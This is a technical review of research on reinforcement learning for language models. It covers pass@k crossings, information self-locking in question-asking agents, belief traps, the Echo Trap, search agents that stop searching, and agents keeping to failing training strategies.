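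Training can raise a model's pass@$k$ at $k = 1$ and lower it at large $k$. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time before training. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With seven attempts per problem, though, the pass@$k$ curves have crossed and the untrained model is slightly ahead. With 128 attempts, the untrained model scores 96%, while the trained model scores 50%.

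### Does outcome-based RL add ability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such crossings in mathematics, code and problems with images. It compared models before and after outcome-based RL, using base models for mathematics and mostly instruction-tuned or distilled ones for code. The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

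One explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at sampling solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model would plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token of a text. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical solutions. But the test covered only two problems, with 16 responses each, and perplexity averages over tokens. In a 1,000-token solution, a single decisive token with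 a one-in-a-million probability raises perplexity by only about 1.4%. The test would therefore miss a solution in which the trained model made one very unusual choice of method and then continued in an ordinary way.

Several variations on the training left the base model ahead at large $k$. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly. So did raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's, so entropy collapse can't be the whole explanation. A KL penalty with a beta of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because the penalty should pull the model back towards the base model's variety. The biased gradient that GRPO's usual penalty produces may be part of the reason, though one ablation is weak evidence.

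Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 beat its base model at every $k$ plotted. This fits the fine-tuning results above, because the stronger model can supply solutions that the base model would almost never sample itself.

#### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The base model's lead at large $k$ might come partly from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Another language model judges each solution several times, and the paper reports results under lenient and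 strict rules for combining the verdicts. Manual inspection showed that the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, frequently reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The paper also offers a proof that outcome-based RL favours correct reasoning, but it covers only the training prompts.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked solutions by hand for the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME. Both papers can be right on this point, because a base model may usually reason badly on a hard problem and still produce one sound solution among hundreds. The AIME check is too small to show how much of the crossing comes from guessing. The results on code are better evidence for Yue and colleagues, because the curves crossed there too and a program is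 unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

#### Different training

Another objection is that the runs were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model. But pass@256 kept falling as their own run continued, so extra steps alone would have to reverse that trend.

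Deng and colleagues blame the usual KL penalty. Their method, RAPO, reverses the direction of the divergence and adjusts the reference model according to reward. The table gives pass@1024 for two sizes of Qwen2.5 model on two years of AIME problems.

| Model | 3B, 2024 | 3B, 2025 | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
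| RAPO | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

RAPO and ordinary GRPO each beat the base model in three of four comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that base models always win at large $k$. However, each competition year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and most of these differences amount to one or two problems. The penalty can't be the only cause of the narrowing, because Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared six algorithms and found no fundamental difference among them.

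The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. On GSM8K, the smaller model's pass@1 rose from 46.9% to 52.7% while its pass@8 fell from 77.6% to 75.5%, so the pass@k curves from before and after training had crossed by eight attempts. Averaged over six benchmarks, though, pass@8 rose slightly in both models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This is plausible because a group of rollouts that all fail gives no training signal, so a model may need easier problems before it can succeed on hard ones.

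Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A softmax gives every token some probability, so in a strict sense all reinforcement learning reweights responses that the base model could already produce. But a solution with a probability of one in a billion is out of reach in practice, and a run that made it common would have added an ability by any useful standard. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many samples we allow the base model. Yue and colleagues allowed up to about a thousand, and by that standard training mostly made their models more reliable at what they could already do. Their result comes from particular runs on models of at most 32 billion parameters, and doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning.

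### What a crossing shows about lock-in

When pass@k curves cross, the trained model has become less likely to solve some problems that the starting model could solve occasionally. That is a reason to suspect lock-in, but it does not fully establish any of the three conditions.

The untrained model can have a higher pass@128 and still be the worse policy. In the two-problem example, it succeeds on 16% of attempts and the trained model on 45%, and training rewards each attempt separately. On the second problem, some other response would get a higher reward than the trained model's, but we can't tell from pass@k whether that response uses a different strategy. In the 2% of attempts where the untrained model succeeds, it might be using the same strategy without making its usual mistake.

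The crossing also doesn't show whether the trained model lost the ability or just uses it less. Suppose its success rate on the second problem falls to 0.1% instead of zero. Its pass@128 is then 56%, still far below the untrained model's 96%, but with 5,000 attempts at each problem it would solve both almost every time. Telling the model to use the missing strategy would take less compute to find out.

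Testing the last condition, that further training doesn't move the model to the better strategy, requires measurements over time. The most relevant result is the fall in pass@256 on Yue and colleagues' training problems. Training made at least some correct solutions rarer, even though the checker would have rewarded them if they had come up in rollouts. The result doesn't include a classification of the lost solutions by strategy.

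A model can be locked in even if its pass@k curve never crosses its base model's, because it can keep getting better at its old strategy and beat the base model at every $k$ that anyone tests. Pass@k also requires a way to check each answer, so researchers can't look for a crossing on most of the tasks for which developers use RLHF.

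## How do agents learn to stop seeking information?

An agent that has to ask for missing facts must be able to ask useful questions and use the answers. Rewarding only the final result may improve neither skill, because each raises the reward only if the agent also has the other. Zou and colleagues, who trained the agent that questions simulated patients, call this failure information self-locking. The evidence comes from outcome-based RL and doesn't show whether RLHF has the same effect.

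### Two skills and how to measure them

Action selection means choosing what to ask or do to get information. Belief tracking means revising one's view of the task after each reply. In the medical task, MediQ, the agent reads a short case description and a question with four possible answers. It then alternates between questioning the patient, played by a second language model, and rating its support for each answer from 0 to 1. After at most eight turns, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

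In preference estimation, the agent has to work out how much a user cares about each of several film attributes. It picks two films and a few attributes, and the user says which film is better on those attributes alone. If one film scores higher on all of them, the agent can predict the answer and learns nothing from it. In a third task, fault-finding, the agent plays a technician who asks yes-or-no questions about a broken device.

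Zou and colleagues score questions and belief updates separately. In the medical task, they score a question by the number of new clinical facts it brings out, and an update by the change in the right answer's lead over its strongest rival. In preference estimation, a question comparing two films is informative if each film beats the other on at least one chosen attribute. They score an update by the change in similarity between the agent's estimate and the user's true preferences.

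As a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with PPO, its belief updates got slightly better on these scores, but its questions did not improve and sometimes got worse, even when the reward rose.

### Why each skill hides the value of the other

Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely conditions, and a single question would settle which. The agent asks it with probability $q$ and, having asked, uses the answer with probability $u$. Otherwise it guesses. Its chance of being right is

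$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,u$$

If an agent uses every answer it gets, always asking instead of never asking raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%. If it uses answers only 1% of the time, the chance rises to just 50.5%. So an agent that rarely uses the answers gets almost no extra reward for asking good questions, and an agent that rarely asks gets almost no extra reward for learning to use the answers.

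If an agent has separate softmax scores for asking a question and for using the answer, and the probability of each starts at 1%, both take about 10,400 exact updates to reach 50% at a learning rate of 1. If the agent already used every answer, asking would reach 50% in about 220 updates. Every exact update improves both skills, so the agent is on a plateau rather than at a local optimum. But with sampled rollouts, only one in 10,000 would at first contain both the question and a proper use of the answer.

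Meanwhile, the agent can raise its reward immediately, without asking any questions, by making better guesses from the clues already in the case description.

Zou and colleagues tested whether weak belief tracking hides the value of good questions. They kept the agent's questions and the answers fixed and varied only what turned the evidence into a belief: the agent itself, hand-written rules or a stronger model. Good questions correlated much more closely with the final reward when the rules or the stronger model did this, so the difference must come from how the answers were used.

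The earlier test with "Unknown" replies measures how much the agent depends on the answers. Belief consistency measures how closely the agent sticks to its initial judgement.

| | Real replies | All "Unknown" | Loss | Belief consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 | 78.7 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 | 92.8 |

Training raised the score by 19.75 points with real replies and by 25 points without any. Better guesses from the case description could therefore account for the whole improvement.

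Zou and colleagues interpret the higher consistency as stubbornness, but it could also come from more accurate first judgements, which an agent has less reason to change. The main results also list a score of 50.50 rather than 61.00 for plain PPO on MediQ, so the "Unknown" test may have used a different run or set of questions.

### What the theorem proves

The theory measures each skill by its effect on belief in the truth. Let $b_t(s^\star)$ be the probability that the agent gives to the true state $s^\star$ at turn $t$, and let $\bar b_t(s^\star)$ be the corresponding probability for an ideal reasoner that chooses questions in the same way as the agent but updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Over $H$ turns, the two measures are

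$$I_{\text{AS}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar b_H(s^\star) - \bar b_0(s^\star)\big]$$

$$C_{\text{BT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \max\big(b_{t+1}(s^\star) - b_t(s^\star),\, 0\big)\Big]$$

$I_{\text{AS}}$ is how much an ideal reasoner would learn from the agent's way of asking. $C_{\text{BT}}$ adds up only the increases in the agent's own belief in the truth. If that belief goes from 0.25 to 0.40, back to 0.30 and up to 0.45, it contributes 0.30, although the net gain is 0.20.

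The locking region contains every setting of the model's weights for which $I_{\text{AS}}$ is at most a threshold $\delta$ and $C_{\text{BT}}$ is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. Inside it, the theorem limits how much one update with learning rate $\eta$ can raise each measure:

$$\Delta I_{\text{AS}} \le \eta\,\alpha\, C_{\text{BT}}, \qquad \Delta C_{\text{BT}} \le \eta\,(\beta_I\, I_{\text{AS}} + \beta_C\, C_{\text{BT}})$$

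where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the task, and both limits leave out terms that are negligible when $\eta$ is small. An agent that makes no use of evidence therefore gets no help in asking better questions. Belief tracking is in a slightly better position, because the $\beta_C$ term lets it improve a little by making better use of the same evidence.

From these limits Zou and colleagues derive a minimum number of updates before the agent can leave the region, roughly

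$$K \approx \frac{1}{\eta m}\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{I_0}$$

where $I_0$ is the initial value of $I_{\text{AS}}$ and $m$ is the larger of $\alpha$ and $\beta_I+\beta_C$. If $\varepsilon$ is ten times $I_0$ and $\eta m$ is 0.001, escape takes at least about 2,300 updates. The bound doesn't rule out escape or say how long it takes in practice, and it is fairly weak. If $I_0$ were ten times smaller, it would only double, whereas in the two-skill example an agent that starts lower takes disproportionately longer.

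The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The expected reward depends only on the agent's final belief in the truth, and small changes in that belief have proportionately small effects.
- The average harm from bad belief updates is the same whatever the agent asks.
- No answer improves the belief, on average, by more than a fixed multiple of $C_{\text{BT}}$.
- No belief that the agent reaches makes its later questions far more informative than they are overall.
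- A difference in belief at one turn has a limited effect on later beliefs.
- Gradients are bounded, and both measures change smoothly with the weights.

The third assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, because if no answer can help a weak agent much, no question can be worth much to it. But a real agent might fail to use most answers and still make good use of an unusually clear one.

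The proof also assumes that the agent's moves towards the truth never add up to more than an ideal reasoner would gain. An agent whose belief wavers could violate this, because $C_{\text{BT}}$ adds up the rises without subtracting the falls. The theorem also treats the updates to the two skills separately, although they share the same weights. It shows how self-locking could arise, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

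### Feedback on individual steps

The remedy, called AREW (for advantage reweighting), labels each step of a rollout as helpful, unhelpful or neither, and then adjusts the advantage $A_t$ that training uses for that step:

$$\hat A_t = A_t + \lambda u_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{cases} 1/n_+ & \text{if step } t \text{ is helpful} \\ -1/n_- & \text{if it is unhelpful} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

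Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of helpful and unhelpful steps in the rollout, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If a rollout has two helpful questions and four unhelpful ones, each helpful question gains $\lambda/2$ and each unhelpful one loses $\lambda/4$. The adjustments sum to zero, and the final reward does not change. A rollout that contains only one kind of step gets no adjustment.

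The labels come from simple rules. In the medical task, a question counts as helpful if the patient gives a real answer and the agent hasn't asked it before. In fault-finding, a question counts as helpful if the answer is "yes" and neutral if it is "no", although a "no" can be just as informative.

Zou and colleagues compared AREW with plain PPO on seven tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested two versions of AREW, one that labelled only questions and one that also labelled belief updates. AREW scored higher than PPO in all 28 comparisons. They call 27 of the gains notable, and the other was 0.4 points. Qwen's score rose from 18.33 to 80.33 on one preference task and from 50.50 to 61.25 on the medical task.

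Labelling only the questions also improved belief tracking. This is good evidence for the coupling, because the agent received no direct feedback on its belief updates.

However, AREW has more information than plain PPO. In preference estimation and fault-finding, it labels belief updates by comparing the agent's belief with the correct answer at every turn, whereas plain PPO uses the correct answer only for the final reward. Adding the same labels to the reward instead of the advantages gave a score of 73.67 on that preference task. Most of the improvement there seems to come from having feedback on each step rather than from how AREW applies it.

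Part of the measured improvement in question quality may also be specific to the labels. On the medical task, quality rose from 0.222 to 0.539 on the researchers' own measure, but only from 0.275 to 0.335 when GPT-5 graded the questions. On the preference task, it rose from 0.049 to 0.834 on the researchers' measure and from 0.177 to 0.669 with GPT-5 grading.

The preference task is therefore the strongest evidence for lock-in. A much better strategy existed under the same final reward, but plain PPO did not find it in 200 updates. The prompt already included an instruction to avoid pairs in which one film is better on every chosen attribute. The agent may still have lacked the ability to do this at first, since AREW could have taught it the skill rather than brought out one it already had.

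A customer-service benchmark produced a different kind of lock-in. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to solve telecom problems, either with its own tools or by talking a simulated customer through the repair. Under plain PPO it relied increasingly on the customer and less on its own tools. This solved some tasks, but the model still struggled with those that needed its own tools. After 70 training steps the average reward was 0.20 with plain PPO and 0.50 with AREW. Zou and colleagues count this as self-locking, but the agent seems to have settled on the easier of two ways to make repairs, which has little to do with how well it sought information.

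### Why would random labels help?

AREW's theory predicts how much inaccurate labels should reduce its benefit. Let $\text{Acc}$ be the share of question labels that point in the right direction, giving more weight to steps that matter more to the update. The extra improvement in $I_{\text{AS}}$ from one update is then proportional to $2\,\text{Acc}-1$. Flipping each label with probability $p$ changes this factor to

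$$(2\,\text{Acc}-1)(1-2p)$$

The benefit should therefore shrink steadily as $p$ rises and disappear at 0.5, where the labels are random. The measured scores do not follow this pattern.

| Task | Plain PPO | p = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation | 18.3 | 80.3 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Fault-finding (hard) | 21.3 | 36.0 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 23.3 |

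On the preference task, flipping 20% of the labels reduced performance far less than flipping 10%, and training with completely random labels still beat plain PPO by 12 points. Zou and colleagues describe these results as a gradual decline that shows robustness. Performance does decline overall, but the theory does not explain why random labels help.

The simplest explanation is that training runs vary widely. If two runs with the same settings can differ by 20 points or more, the order of the scores means little, and some of the smaller gains among the 28 comparisons are uncertain too. Random labels may also help the agent explore. They don't favour any direction on average, but they disturb each update, which could move a policy off a plateau. Repeated runs at each noise level would help separate these explanations, especially alongside runs with random noise added directly to the advantages.

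The two rows also seem to test different versions of AREW. When no labels are flipped, the preference score matches the version that labels both skills, but the fault-finding score matches the version that labels only questions.

### Belief traps

Training can also make good questions less common by penalizing them for what happens later in the rollout. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, start with an agent whose weights are fixed and assume that its errors in updating beliefs grow as its beliefs move away from the truth. Under this and some milder assumptions, they prove that past a certain distance, further questions bring the agent no closer to the truth on average. They call this a belief trap. It resembles in-task lock-in, though the agent may lack the ability to do better.

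Suppose an agent's first question raises its estimated chance of success from 0.25 to 0.50, but the agent then gets confused and repeats itself until the chance falls to 0.10. If PPO gives later turns full weight, the question's average advantage is the final chance minus the estimate before the question, which is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. If the rollout had stopped right after the question, the advantage would have been +0.25. Training discourages a good question because of what the agent did afterwards.

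A second theorem gives a sufficient condition for this reversal. In the form stated in the main text, and with later turns at full weight, the condition is

$$\kappa\,\rho\,L > \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of turns from the question to the trap, $L$ is the length of the rest of the rollout, $\rho$ is the least average fall in belief per turn, and $\kappa$ is the slowest rate at which estimated value rises with belief. If values lie between 0 and 1, as they should for a right-or-wrong reward, this condition can never hold. The belief can't fall by more than 1 in total, so $\rho L$ is at most 1. So is $\kappa$, while $\Delta$ is at least 1. The bound is too loose, because it allows every turn before the trap to gain a full point of value. The reversal itself is still possible, as the example shows, and measurements on failed rollouts did find that the advantages of early tokens drifted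 downwards.

One remedy, T³, stops a training rollout when progress seems to have stalled. When the agent must identify hidden circuits, for instance, T³ stops the rollout after three questions in a row that rule out no candidates. This raised the accuracy of PPO from 61.67 to 77.83. In a number-guessing game, T³ raised the accuracy of GRPO from 61.26 to 91.36.

Plain outcome-based RL also did well on some of these tasks. PPO alone raised accuracy from 12.50 to 61.67 on circuits and from 20.94 to 91.62 on number guessing, so agents that have to gather information do not always self-lock. But in film recommendation, the untrained model scored 27.67, and plain training lowered the score to 24.33 with PPO, 12.00 with GRPO and 14.67 with GSPO. With T³, training with each of the three algorithms raised the score above 27.67.

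Giving each circuit rollout a 10% chance of stopping at every step also raised accuracy, from 61.67 to 69.00, but a 50% chance reduced it to 13.17. Shorter rollouts may help even when they don't end at the right point, or the gain at 10% may again be variation between runs.

A belief trap starts within a single task and affects training by giving good questions a negative advantage. In self-locking, the training signal for good questions can have the correct sign but be too weak to improve the agent's questions. Both could occur in the same run, and a low question score would not be enough to distinguish them.

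### The Echo Trap

Agents can also lose variety in their reasoning when there is nothing to ask about. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models, most with only 0.5 billion parameters, on small games with rewards computed by fixed rules. In many runs, the score rose at first and later collapsed, while the reasoning shrank to a few stock phrases. They call this the Echo Trap because the model keeps reinforcing patterns from its own rollouts.

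The main illustration is a choice between two options. "Phoenix" always gives a reward of 0.15, while "Dragon" gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.25. Before training, the model's outputs varied in how they interpreted the names. By step 150, they all stated the choice of Dragon in nearly the same words. The repetitive reasoning may be a warning sign, but this example isn't lock-in because Dragon is the optimal choice.

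In FrozenLake, where the agent must cross slippery ice, the spread of rewards between PPO rollouts dropped sharply at about step 40, and the average reward collapsed at about step 90. The collapse did not occur when Wang and colleagues trained only on the half of the prompts with the most varied rewards. This fits the earlier point that a model learns little from rollouts with equal rewards.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. A model trained without written reasoning solved 20.7% of puzzles, compared with 21.5% for the model trained with it, so the reward did little to encourage long reasoning.

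Supervised fine-tuning on computed solutions reached 74.6% on Sokoban, compared with 20.3% for reinforcement learning, so a model of this size can learn a much better policy than the one reinforcement learning produced. But the model might never have produced those solutions itself, so the comparison doesn't show that the model trained by reinforcement learning could already have used the better policy.

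The Echo Trap occurs in Sokoban, where the agent can see the whole board, so it does not depend on the agent asking poor questions or failing to use the answers. A model's reasoning can also become useless without repeating the same phrases. In template collapse, the reasoning still varies but no longer depends on the problem.

### Search agents that stop searching

A search agent can look things up or answer from memory, which makes it easy to see when it stops seeking information. In one outcome-based run described in *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), the agent stopped searching within 100 steps. The table gives results on a fixed set of 1,000 questions.

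| Step | Attempts with a search | Attempts with a final answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.6% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 99.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 0% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

At step 300, half of the attempts ended without an answer. Giving up search made the system finish almost every time, which may be why training reinforced this change. Yet the system answered fewer questions correctly than before, and it did not start searching again in the next 100 steps. Once no attempt includes a search, training has no successful searches to reinforce.

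This run comes close to meeting all three conditions for lock-in. Searching had earned more reward, the model could search at step 200, and further training did not bring searching back. But this is only one run, and it is unclear whether the later model could still search well if told to.

Other studies found less extreme versions. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) reports that agents trained only on final answers sometimes skipped necessary searches, repeated earlier ones or wrote invalid queries. Attempts with these faults were less accurate, although harder questions could have caused both the faults and the errors. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), agents used their search tools less and less early in training, partly because they learned to avoid overlong rollouts. Tool use later rose again when the reward also covered the evidence behind an answer. The outcome reward was also slightly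 higher, which suggests the extra searches were useful.

Outcome-based RL can also teach agents to search far too much, as *SAAS* (2026) describes. A fixed penalty for searching reduced searches but also discouraged necessary ones, and accuracy fell below that of plain outcome-based training. As the agents learned, they could answer more questions without searching, so some decline in searching was appropriate. A decline is therefore evidence of lock-in only if the agent stops searching on questions it would answer better with a search.

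## Do agents keep to a failing strategy within a single task?

AI agents often keep to a failing strategy within a task, at least in long machine-learning projects and in search problems built to test exploration. This in-task lock-in differs from information self-locking, which develops over many training updates. Most of the evidence comes from observing agents that have already been trained, so it can't show what caused the behavior. Only one of the studies below compares the same models before and after reinforcement learning, and in that study the training increased exploration.

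### How often agents change strategy

Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 runs from PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives an agent a base model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a test. The runs covered seven tests, four base models and 20 pairings of a language model with an agent framework (the software through which the model issues commands). Agents started training in 900 of the runs and launched 5,111 training jobs in total.

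If a run contains $T$ training jobs and the agent changes strategy $c$ times between one job and the next, the switch rate is

$$\rho = \frac{c}{T-1}$$

An agent that runs three jobs with supervised fine-tuning and then two with reinforcement learning has a switch rate of 25%. If it instead uses reinforcement learning only for the third job and then returns to supervised fine-tuning, the rate is 50%. The rate measures how often the agent changes method, regardless of whether the changes are good.

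Across all runs, agents changed strategy in 74 of 3,557 pairs of successive jobs (2.1%). They changed the data source in 38 of these pairs, the training algorithm in 35 and the training stages in one. The 35 algorithm changes occurred in 16 runs, and 15 of these changes were returns to supervised fine-tuning.

The table shows how each framework usually began and how often it changed strategy, overall and on two of the tests. "Adapter" means the agent trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

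| Framework | Most common first strategy | Switch rate, all tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | BFCL (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Supervised, all weights (71.9%) | 4.5% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Codex CLI | Supervised, adapter (89.5%) | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| OpenCode | Supervised, all weights (66.4%) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0% |

On BFCL, the models trained by Claude Code averaged 86%, so Claude Code had little reason to change strategy. On AIME, average scores were below 5% for every framework. Claude Code changed strategy more often there, but the other two frameworks hardly did.

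Lim and colleagues conclude that the default strategy depends on the agent rather than the task. Claude Code trained all the weights more often than Codex CLI in every combination of test and base model, and Codex CLI used adapters more often. The evidence that the default doesn't depend on the task is stronger than the evidence that it depends on the agent, because both defaults are forms of supervised fine-tuning and many engineers would call the choice between them a detail of execution. If so, all three frameworks usually start the same way, whatever the test.

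The 2.1% figure is probably somewhat too low. The researchers could identify the data source from the logs for only 1,801 of 4,344 supervised jobs, and could follow it across 1,401 pairs. The source changed in 38 of those pairs, or 2.7%. If the remaining pairs were similar, the overall switch rate would be about 3.7%, which is still low.

### Experience, computation and human instructions

Lim and colleagues then tried to get an agent to change strategy. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, had to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base for tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and competition mathematics (AIME 2025).

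In one set of runs the agent had a journal for its experiments, a library of practical advice on training, and a second agent that evaluated each trained model and suggested improvements. The average score over the three tests rose from 33.34 to 48.55. In the runs the researchers checked, one per test, the agent acted on all 22 suggestions about execution, such as output formatting, and on none of the 21 about strategy.

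Many of those 21 suggestions repeated the same advice. On HumanEval, the evaluator advised using reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 rounds. The agent wrote the necessary scripts but launched 14 supervised fine-tuning jobs and no reinforcement learning jobs. On AIME, the agent was already using reinforcement learning and ignored three suggestions to add a supervised stage first, so it did not always favor supervised fine-tuning. Ignoring those suggestions may have been right, because in another AIME experiment the agent found that the base model could already produce the required answer format without a supervised stage.

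The researchers tracked how scores changed as the agent used more tokens. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME, the agent solved one more problem with 14 million extra tokens. This is weak evidence of lock-in because no condition varied computation alone, and an agent that had already found the best strategy would also show diminishing returns.

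Human intervention had more effect. On AIME, a reviewer rejected the agent's plan before training began and asked it to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning. The agent did this competently, but its score peaked within the first few jobs. Most later models scored zero, and the agent kept adjusting settings instead of returning to its best model or trying something else.

Finally, the researchers took one completed run per test and restarted the agent from midway through it with a new instruction. One version of the instruction named a different strategy, which always included reinforcement learning. Another only asked the agent to reconsider its current strategy.

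| Test | Original run | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.76% | 48.0% | 65.20% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

When asked only to reconsider, the agent kept supervised fine-tuning on all three tests. A missing reminder therefore doesn't explain the lock-in.

### Would another strategy really have been better?

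The most striking result, a gain of 17.44 points on GSM8K, may reflect execution more than strategy. Lim and colleagues call the score lost to the choice of strategy the strategy gap, and the score lost to imperfect execution the execution gap. If supervised fine-tuning could not have taken this model beyond 48%, all 17.44 points belong to the strategy gap. But in another GSM8K run they describe, Claude Code raised a model from 10% to 65% with four rounds of supervised fine-tuning. If supervised fine-tuning could have reached 65% here too, the original run had an execution gap of about 17 points, and the comparison doesn't establish any strategy gap.

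The HumanEval result has the same weakness. The run that switched reached 62.8%, but in a different run the agent reached 62% to 63% (102 to 103 of 164 problems) with supervised fine-tuning alone.

Both original runs were also unusually poor. Runs with the same journal, library and evaluator averaged 77.30% on GSM8K and 62.80% on HumanEval. The comparisons therefore show only that, from a bad position and in the time that remained, switching worked better than what the agent did next, not that reinforcement learning can ultimately reach a higher score.

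Each test had only one restart of each kind, so chance could also explain the gains from switching. On HumanEval, the original run and the one asked to reconsider both continued with supervised fine-tuning from the same point, yet they finished 20.3 points apart, almost twice the 10.8 points gained by switching. On GSM8K, the corresponding runs finished with almost the same score, so chance is a less likely explanation for the gain there.

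The researchers also chose the moment and the new strategy after seeing how the original runs had ended, an advantage the agent didn't have. But reinforcement learning is a fairly obvious option when a program can check the answers, and the evaluator agent had repeatedly recommended it without human help.

Trying a new strategy used up a good part of an agent's ten hours, since agents that trained at all launched fewer than six jobs on average. But the restarted runs did better even though they had to switch in the time they had left, which suggests that saving time was not a good reason to keep the old strategy. On AIME, for example, the new training took about three and a half of the remaining five hours.

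A failed switch also does limited harm, because the agent can still submit an earlier model. If, for example, staying with the old strategy would add 2 points and a successful switch would add 17, switching is worthwhile on average when its chance of success is above 12%. The changes that agents made on their own had mixed results. On a writing test, one switch from supervised fine-tuning to DPO raised the win rate from 8% to 16.7%, while another lowered the score from 0.539 to 0.478.

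Lock-in within a task also depends on the software around the model. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that draws up a list of candidate strategies from more than 300 research papers before training starts. One agent then proposes a single change at a time, another carries it out, and a third analyses the result. The system switched strategy in 37.50% of transitions, compared with 9.49% for Claude Code. These rates count any change of training objective or data source, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2.1%. When both used GLM-5.2, the system scored 39.02 overall on PostTrainBench and Claude Code scored 31.70.

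The same weights can therefore produce more varied behaviour in a different set-up. The switch rate is higher partly because the system is designed to propose a new change at every step. Removing the list of strategies lowered the score by 5.26 points on one base model, which suggests that having the alternatives listed helped. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from switching itself.

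### Search tasks with tempting early answers

Small artificial tasks make it easier to tell whether a better strategy exists. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave language models a fixed number of queries to find the best answer in a hidden environment. Each environment contains answers that look good early on but lead nowhere:

- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one narrow peak that is far higher.
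- In TreeSearch, some branches start with high rewards and then level off, while others start low and end much higher.
- In MaxSatSearch, the model chooses 15 true-or-false settings, and most of the score depends on getting four particular settings right together.

The researchers compared the models with simple programs that explore widely before concentrating on the best answer found so far. In MaxSatSearch, for example, the program spends 24 of its 48 queries on random guesses. Each guess has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the four crucial settings right, so the program has a 79% chance of doing so at least once.

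The table gives the average score with 48 queries, as a share of the maximum. The models made the queries either in one continuous attempt or in four separate attempts of 12, where only the best of the four counted.

| Searcher | HillSearch, one / four attempts | TreeSearch, one / four | MaxSatSearch, one / four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.33 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.45 / 0.63 |
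| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Simple program | 0.97 / – | 0.96 / – | 0.84 / – |

In a failed attempt at HillSearch, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct spread its first six queries over the curve and then placed the other 42 near low hills. More reasoning did not reliably help; for example, GPT-5 mini scored 0.77 on HillSearch with minimal reasoning and 0.58 with medium reasoning.

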